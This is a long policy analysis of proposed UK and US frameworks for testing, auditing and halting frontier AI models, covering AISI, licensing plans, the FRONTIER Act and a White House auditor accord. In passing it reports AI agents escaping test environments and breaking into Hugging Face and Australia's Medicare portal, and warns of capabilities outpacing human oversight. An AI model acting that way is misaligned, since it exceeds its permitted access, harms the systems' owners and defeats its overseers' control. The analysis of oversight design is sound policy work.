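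A statute of this kind might have given AISI some protection from ministers, who have since renamed it and moved it to another department without a vote. It would not have got AISI into the September 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic could still have left AISI out.

Neither promise had produced a law by late 2026. In a September letter, Narayan, the AI minister, told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In November the committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

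The Tony Blair Institute's plan is close to the original promise. It wants AISI to be an independent technical body that improves the science of testing, promotes common international methods and supports outside assessments of models and their developers. It opposes making AISI a regulator.

### ControlAI's plan to turn AISI into the regulator

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants AISI to license AI companies. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes this as an existing government promise. That overstates the January 2025 promise, since an institute can have a statutory basis and still only give advice.

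Under the plan, a developer would need a training licence before using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The developer would have to explain how it would reduce the risks and how it would shut the system down if they became unacceptable. A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which AISI would grant automatically if the product did not make the model significantly more capable.

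Data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a compute licence, and they would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. This limit is low enough to cover many sites that could not train a frontier model in a useful time, since a data centre running constantly at that speed would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

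An AI Security Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. AISI would therefore do nearly all the jobs that Britain now leaves to companies. Its testers would work in the same organisation as the people with the power to act on alarming findings.

The training licence makes less use of AISI's strengths. AISI is good at testing models, but it would have to grant or refuse this licence before the model existed. It could test the developer's earlier models and examine its plans, but it would have to base its decision largely on a forecast.

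ControlAI also wants to ban AI systems of any size from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their test environments, or improving other AI systems. Developers would not be allowed to build or deploy a system without a robust safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its dangerous capabilities were under control.

In some cases, these lines would be easier to apply than a phrase like "reasonably hardened targets". For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 plainly left their test environment. But the ban on AI improving AI would cover work that leading companies already do every day. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August. A regulator that applied the ban strictly would have to stop much of that work, at least in any company it had power over.

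### Proposals for a separate regulator

The Commons committee takes the opposite view of AISI. *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, praised the institute's testing and research, stated that AISI "is not a regulator", and called for protecting its access to talent and companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee reportedly wants a separate statutory regulator with the powers AISI lacks.

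The committee identified ten gaps in British arrangements, several of which affect the steps between testing a model and deciding what to do about it. Britain has no agreed definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds, so nobody in government has set the line. It has no legal right of access to models, no independent verification of safety claims and no requirement for companies to produce safety evidence before release, so a public body may lack the evidence to judge whether a model is too dangerous. If a public body did reach that judgment, the government would have no power to restrict or halt the model.

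The other gaps concern matters a pre-release test might miss. The committee wants controls on how companies train models and use them internally, compulsory incident reporting, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models. It also wants better ways for victims to get redress and more protection for whistleblowers.

The committee said that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide how much risk is acceptable. This fits the argument that testers should not make that decision. The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". When they differ, the company's assessment currently prevails.

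The committee did not think a regulator would be enough. It suggested combining specific rules for known risks with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm could matter as much as a new regulator, because it would require a company to act on a dangerous test result even if no official had seen it.

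The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, had proposed a different kind of body two months earlier. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and the difficulty of getting a remedy. The committee called for one independent body, established by statute, to watch for harms, oversee AI companies and take up the public's concerns. The body would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and impose sanctions, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

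The committee also complained that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of one that poses unacceptable risks. But its proposed body would have a very wide remit. The same officials might handle both a biased recruitment program and a model that can take over company networks. They would constantly receive complaints about ordinary products, but the most serious danger from a frontier model might prompt none until it was too late. The body would therefore need a protected team for frontier models, or it would have to rely on AISI for them.

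*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposes a regulator with a narrower remit. It would be flexible and principles-based, and would cover the most advanced AI development. This would change the long-standing British policy of regulating how people use AI but not how companies develop it.

A detailed rule might require a company to run 100 attacks on a particular practice network, while a principle might require it to test a model's hacking ability thoroughly enough to justify releasing it. Under principles-based regulation, the company normally chooses its own tests and the regulator judges whether they were good enough. The principle would remain useful for the next generation of models, whereas AISI's toughest practice network did not. But the company and the regulator could disagree about what "thoroughly enough"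 means, and a court reviewing their dispute would have less guidance than under a detailed rule.

The table compares the four designs. The entries for the Centre for the Governance of AI follow the usual practice of principles-based regulators.

| Design | Who sets the line | Who tests | Who gives the verdict | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A board inside AISI | AISI, alongside evidence from the company | AISI, by granting or refusing a licence | The board |
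| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | The government, accountable to Parliament | AISI and other independent experts | Reportedly a separate regulator | Reportedly a separate regulator |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | An oversight body, through codes of practice | Companies, unless a new law lets regulators test too | The oversight body | The oversight body, if the new law lets it block releases as well as impose sanctions |
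| Centre for the Governance of AI | A regulator, through broad principles | Mostly the company | The regulator | The regulator, if Parliament gives it that power |

In the three designs with a separate regulator, companies might still be guarded with AISI if the regulator could use AISI's results to block a release. Giving the regulator its own testers would avoid this, but the regulator would have to hire from the same small group of specialists as AISI.

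### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government has meanwhile begun to create a limited power over AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It also requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

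On October 12, 2026, Narayan told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products, and that it would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In a speech the same day, he listed three aims for the changes: identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, reducing the risks that AI poses to essential services, and making sure that somebody can properly review serious incidents (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

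The government tabled its new clause on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from happening again.

Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would reach much further. On this reading, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and order developers to test their own models, and politicians could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply.

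The Bill would apply to AI companies as suppliers. If a British energy company used an American model to help run its network, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier to an essential service and apply the new powers to it. Smith says the same could happen if the energy company or a data centre used something built on an open-weight model, even if the model's developer had never dealt with either of them.

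The two descriptions are compatible, because the government explains what it wants the power for and Smith explains how else ministers could use it. Secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, could confine inspections to companies involved in an incident or allow routine testing. The government says this legislation will follow after it has consulted industry.

On Smith's reading, the clause would give the British state its first legal power to test a frontier model without the developer's agreement. But the power would depend on the company's role as a supplier rather than on how dangerous its model was. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, no British hospital or power company could have been using it. Officials might still have had powers over Anthropic because of its other models, but the wording of the rules would determine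 whether they could have demanded an unreleased one. Being able to penalise a company for refusing an inspection also would not, by itself, let officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

The power would belong to the government, and Narayan did not announce that AISI would become an inspector. He did give it a role in planning for incidents, working with the culture and digital department and the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to respond to and contain AI agents that get out of control.

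Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, told Muncaster that the success of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident". She said companies also need to monitor their agents, because they cannot report incidents they don't notice. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light.

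Smith objects to how the government introduced the clause as well as to its content. The Bill had reached the last stage at which Parliament could make substantial amendments, and she expected Monday, October 26, to be the only real opportunity for scrutiny. That is a fair complaint about a power that could apply to companies worldwide. The promised consultation would give industry another chance to comment, but members of Parliament can usually only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it.

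The Bill was not yet law on November 30, when the government said it would table another amendment, which would commit it to reviewing whether the Bill's rules should also cover government services. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee intends to judge the new AI protections against evidence from companies about their testing and incident reporting, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

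### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On November 29, 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the pace of AI development. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, and it appeared the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development. They described how far it would go as "highly uncertain". Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that they cited company figures, including Anthropic's 26% and an OpenAI estimate that its research agents' work in September was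 worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

AISI's own measurements had also shown that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five. AISI said the strongest models released since February were improving even faster.

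The directors concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they described this as a belief about which they remained highly uncertain. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The November letter went well beyond reporting test results. It combined AISI's tests with company data to forecast where a whole industry was heading, and called the forecast worrying. AISI's April evaluation of Mythos Preview, by contrast, described what one model did on two practice networks. The letter comes closer to a verdict than anything else AISI is known to have published, although it did not assess a particular model or apply a capability line.

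It is harder to tell whether the directors urged a course of action. They don't ask for a law, a delay or a new regulator in any of the passages that Burnham read out or journalists quoted. In that respect the letter resembles AISI's December 2025 report. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the institute said that report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

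In their closing sentence, De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once the acceleration was "already under way", as quoted by Self (2026), in *Burnham*. If that is right, a government that waits for proof will act too late. The directors left the prime minister to draw that conclusion, but it is hard to draw any other from their warning.

An advisor can reasonably write such a sentence. A doctor who tells a patient that a tumour may not cause symptoms until it is untreatable states a fact about the disease and also gives the patient a reason to hurry. AISI would have crossed into policy by telling Burnham how to respond, but it would have failed as an advisor if it had left the warning out because somebody might act on it.

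The letter became public because Burnham wanted it to. He could have kept it private, and AISI's directors, whose office answers to him, might have found it hard to object. A statute giving AISI the right to publish its warnings would remove this dependence on him without making AISI a regulator.

### What Burnham did with the letter

On November 30, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers. He said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He had also been dealing with a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI.

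Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. And AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree the compact in 2027, when Britain takes over its presidency.

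The prime minister suggested that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). That could give testers much better access than a few days with a finished model, because they could see how a company trains a model and which warnings it ignores. But the testers might also come to depend on the company's goodwill, as Boeing's representatives did while working on the FAA's behalf.

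Burnham expanded AISI's work to include publishing details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December and offering its expertise to other countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. If governments adopt the standards, AISI will be somewhat closer to setting rules, though its tests remain voluntary.

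He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This gives AISI an obvious place in government to send its warnings. Ministers on the committee could decide where the danger lines should be and what should happen when a model crosses one, but they would still need legislation to make a company comply.

Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies were worried and had told him that somebody needed to intervene. Their worry is a good reason to expect some cooperation, but a weaker reason to expect the companies to publish embarrassing evidence, which was the problem Byrne had raised.

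### American and Chinese developers

On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued on the BBC that frontier development happens mainly in the United States and China, which limits what British legislation can do, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it acted alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) contrasts his view with that of Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. A day earlier, she had called for developers to let independent researchers test advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release, just as aircraft makers and drug companies must undergo safety checks.

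Reynolds's point about geography is serious, and the Commons committee accepts the underlying fact. Under ControlAI's training licence, for example, a British regulator would have no practical way to make an American company apply before training a model in Texas. It could more easily enforce the requirement on Google DeepMind, which is based in London, though its parent is American.

Britain can still set conditions for selling a model to British customers, as the EU does for cars. But keeping a dangerous model out of the British market would do little to protect Britain from it. A criminal in another country could use the model to attack a British hospital, while the hospital's defenders would not have access to it. Security researchers recently used OpenAI and Google models to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. Reynolds is right that Britain needs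 such tools.

The size of the risk to access is less clear. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that compared model releases elsewhere with those in the United States. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She attributes the British delays to "regulatory friction", but Britain had no law on frontier models, so a testing requirement cannot explain them. The EU's figure is four percentage points higher, and the AI Act and other European laws may each account for some of the difference. This suggests that a company might hold back a few models from a country with strict rules, not that it would abandon the country. However, Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so companies would lose less by leaving it out.

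Reynolds's argument also applies better to some of the proposed powers than to others. Britain could lose access to models if a regulator had the power to halt them. A duty to let AISI test any model before its sale in Britain would demand much less from a company, particularly one that already lets AISI test its models voluntarily. The company would lose the ability to refuse, but it could still launch on the planned date. Business Quarter paraphrased Reynolds as warning of laws "designed to restrict the pace of development", and this duty would not have to slow development.

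It would also do nothing about a model that the company did not offer for sale in Britain, such as Mythos 5.1 at its launch. Britain needs the American government's agreement for those models, and that government showed in September that it could ask companies to make AISI wait. AISI needs no permission to test the open-weight models that Chinese developers publish, but no British law can make those developers hand over a model a month before publishing it.

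The Manchester Compact is the government's answer to these limits. Common standards would give companies less reason to avoid Britain, and American and Chinese regulators could apply them to developers that Britain cannot reach. The American and Chinese governments would both have to agree. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham told MPs the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. His government has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the negotiations end.

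Money limits what Britain can do in the meantime. Metreweli put AISI's funding at £80 million a year and the world's spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, about 25,000 times as much.

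## American plans for a review agency or outside auditors

Most frontier developers are American, so Congress could pass laws that bind companies a British regulator would struggle to control. Several American plans appeared in 2026, some prompted by the June shutdown of two Anthropic models. One would make CAISI part of a body that judges when a line is crossed, some would keep the government's testers as advisors, and others would have private auditors do much of the judging.

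### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, has the most complete design for an arbiter. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, have third parties validate the results and put its findings in writing.

If someone reported a credible and acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse without independent validation and a written determination within 30 days.

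AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, but Rasser says the agency could work within 72 hours because it would check one specific claim against measurements it already had from the pre-release review. In June, for example, it would have tried to reproduce Amazon's jailbreak and compared what the technique unlocked with the model's known hacking ability. That seems feasible, but the agency would have nothing to compare against if the claim involved a kind of danger that the first review hadn't measured.

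The remedy would depend on what the agency found.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who want to misuse the model | Release on conditions, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and involvement of other agencies |

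Rasser argues that this would have given officials options in June between doing nothing and switching off two models worldwide. It would not have settled the dispute by itself. Anthropic said Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak, while the government said the technique opened up a high-risk ability. Someone would also have to turn words like "moderate" and "high-risk" into tasks and scores, and Rasser does not say who.

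Rasser treats creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act as separate problems because Congress could solve one without the other. If Congress only created a better tester, officials with an alarming result would still have to use a law written for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. If it only passed an emergency power, an official could use that power just because a rival company complained. Rasser therefore wants Congress to write a power for this purpose, with time limits, proportionate remedies and court review.

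The government would have the burden of proof throughout, so an uncertain result, such as 8 successes in 20 runs when the line is set at 50%, would favour release.

Rasser also tries to stop industry or politicians from capturing the agency. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and rules would limit conflicts of interest and quick moves between the agency and industry. Several accredited evaluators would compete for the outside work. Congress, not company fees, would fund the agency, which would expire unless Congress renewed it. Congress could then let a bad agency lapse, but companies would also have a regular opportunity to lobby for a weaker one.

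### Testers that could not block a release

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to disclose CAISI's findings and its own response.

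This would make CAISI something like the National Transportation Safety Board, with a legal right to evidence but no control over the remedy. However, the board publishes its own findings, while OpenAI's plan would require the developer to publish them, so readers would again depend on the company's description of the test.

OpenAI's plan also sets CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it because it had too few people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would then bind companies least when CAISI was most overloaded. She suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. She also points out that making a company pay for a catastrophe afterwards would not undo it.

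OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This would put some pressure on companies to have their systems tested, but a company could satisfy the rule by taking the test, whatever the result.

Anthropic published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's. The plan proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without such a test.

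*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models, while officials with security clearance keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get models early.

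These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. They are less independent of the government, because they work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of its main customer. The plan would improve the evidence behind a designation but would not give anyone new power to stop a release.

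### The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. The draft would establish CAISI in law and have the commerce secretary appoint its director. CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards on security problems such as tampering with models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The Energy Department and NIST would run a separate programme to test AI systems, giving priority to finding security weaknesses.

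Under the draft, CAISI would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, and would not itself judge whether a model was safe to release. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework with their own risk thresholds and hire a licensed auditor to check whether they followed the framework and whether it was good enough. Breaking the transparency rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court to order compliance.

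On July 23, the day Rasser published his plan, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill keeps the auditors and adds a power to stop a model. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an auditor's assessment at least every six months. The auditor would send its report to the government and the company at the same time.

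Under the bill, a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. An auditor who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would expect a loss of $1 billion and pass the company, while one who put it at 10% would expect a loss of $10 billion and fail it. Weighing benefits against danger is a political judgment as well as a technical one, and under the bill a private firm hired by the company makes it first.

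Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design because it avoids fixing detailed technical standards in law, which lets oversight change as models do. But without a common standard, a company could look for the auditor with the most favorable estimates.

The bill includes some protection against this. The government could revoke an auditor's licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the company ignored. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. TÜV Rheinland, which French courts held responsible for overlooking warning signs about breast implants, had no such limit on its liability.

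An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could restrict or suspend the model.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | Up to 90 days, renewable |
| What the secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Who sees it | The company and, within three days, congressional committees | The public too, with redactions |
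| Review | A hearing in the Commerce Department; courts can hear only constitutional claims | A federal court in Washington |

The June restrictions lasted 18 days. A provisional order could have produced the same shutdown and ended before the secretary had to publish a finding or defend the order's technical basis in court. Anthropic would have been better informed under such an order, which would have had to describe the circumstances behind the risk and any fix that could remove it.

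A final order needs a technical assessment only if the secretary has published methods for making one, so a secretary could avoid the requirement by never publishing any. The secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. The bill therefore gives the final decision in an emergency to a politician, in the same office that restricted Anthropic's models in June.

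The bill would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not use export controls for that purpose. But they could still cite a different reason, such as the danger of foreign military intelligence using the model, and argue that the limit did not apply.

Neither text had become law by early December. The Great American Act was a discussion draft, so Congress could not vote on it. In September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, which should help a new version, though the president would still have to sign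 it.

The FRONTIER Act also omits the draft's text establishing CAISI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces that text to a separate bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Congress could therefore pass the FRONTIER Act without giving CAISI a basis in law.

### The White House accord and its auditors

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach to outside auditing. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as evidence that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

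The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories agreed on dates at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
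| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This covers incidents like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, but not obviously a person using a model to make a biological weapon.

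A company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dates also don't determine whether an auditor will test models or check paperwork, what standard it will apply, or whether the public will see the results. An auditor who found a model dangerous might be able to tell only the company.

The published commitments name no public body to judge the auditor's findings. The nearest substitute is the board committee, which will review whether the company has kept to the accord. Its members may be independent of management, but they sit on the board of the company they are reviewing. CAISI could check the auditors' work, though none of the deadlines covers that work.

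The December agreement also gave six companies four weeks to hire auditors, although Khan had written in June that a pool of firms qualified to audit frontier AI did not meaningfully exist. She suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Private assessors make more sense when there are too many products for officials to check.

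The administration can still put pressure on a company that neglects its promises. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's October warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". After June, companies have reason to take such a warning seriously. But such pressure depends on what officials want at the time, and it gives companies no rule for judging whether an audit was good enough.

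### Money and staff

CAISI has about 30 staff, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Most plans that give the government more work would need far more than that.

| Plan | Who gives the verdict | Who could stop a model | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | The new agency | The agency, subject to the courts | Cites estimates of $84 million and $100 million a year |
| OpenAI | The developer, after CAISI's tests | Nobody new | "Sufficient funding", with no figure |
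| Federation of American Scientists | National security agencies | Nobody new | Relies on research centres with existing government contracts |
| Great American Act draft | Licensed auditors, on the company's framework | No special power; courts could order compliance | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed auditors, and the commerce secretary in an emergency | The commerce secretary | No authorised budget, and fees only for registering developers |
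| White House accord | Not settled | Nobody new | Companies hire the auditors |

Thirty people are too few for Rasser's agency, by a rough calculation. If five developers each released a major model every ten weeks, the gap between Anthropic's last two Mythos models, it would have 26 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days, two would be under way at any time on average, and more when launches coincided. CAISI would have to split its whole staff between them and still find people for emergencies and research.

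A review agency would need more than funding to recruit enough experts. Khan expects secure facilities and salaries for scarce experts to cost more than the computing power for tests. Rasser would let the agency pay above normal government rates and borrow specialists from the NSA and the national laboratories. The Great American draft also allows higher pay, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for creating the position of Under Secretary in a single line of definitions. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks and auditors, set up reporting systems and define which changes to a model count as substantial. The Under Secretary would also have to build an office from nothing, because the bill never mentions CAISI.

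### Objections to licensing

Opponents of licensing fear that officials would delay useful models. OpenAI warns against a "single institutional gatekeeper" and wants developers to remain free to improve a model through frequent releases. A 30-day review would take up almost half of a ten-week release cycle.

Rasser replies that the review could run alongside the tests companies already do, and that businesses can plan for a known delay better than for a sudden shutdown. This is persuasive if the model is nearly finished 30 days before launch, but less so if the company keeps training it during the review, because the testers would be judging an outdated version. Rasser also thinks approval could help companies sell abroad, as FedRAMP, a federal security check, helped cloud providers sell to government agencies.

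A more serious worry is that a government that must approve every model could attach political conditions unrelated to safety. In a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic over military uses of its models, an administration with a veto could delay the company's next model until the company gave in. Officials could also press a company to change how its model discusses politics. Obernolte and Trahan evidently took that danger seriously, since their draft orders a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech.

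Written findings and court review would make such demands riskier for officials, who would have to invent a technical reason and defend it. Rasser adds that companies already face political pressure with fewer protections, and the June order is evidence for this. But a permanent review would give officials a chance to apply pressure at every launch, while an emergency power gives them one only when they are willing to claim an emergency.

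### Doubts about the office's independence

According to Rasser, many safety advocates want stronger oversight but doubt that CAISI could provide it. CAISI's work has changed with the administration, and the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. A director who expected to be dismissed for an unwelcome verdict might soften it or not investigate at all.

The Great American draft would keep the secretary's power to choose the director. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary choose the Under Secretary too, although the president appoints the Commerce Department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, according to the LessWrong post. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state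 safeguards. An employee who saw the office ignore a dangerous model would have fewer places to take the evidence.

Rasser accepts the criticism of today's CAISI and treats it as a reason to pass a law with fixed terms and protected funding. Fixed terms may protect the agency less than he hopes, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not shield the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. A president would find it harder to quietly evade a duty to publish unclassified findings, because the public would notice if the agency finished a review and released nothing.
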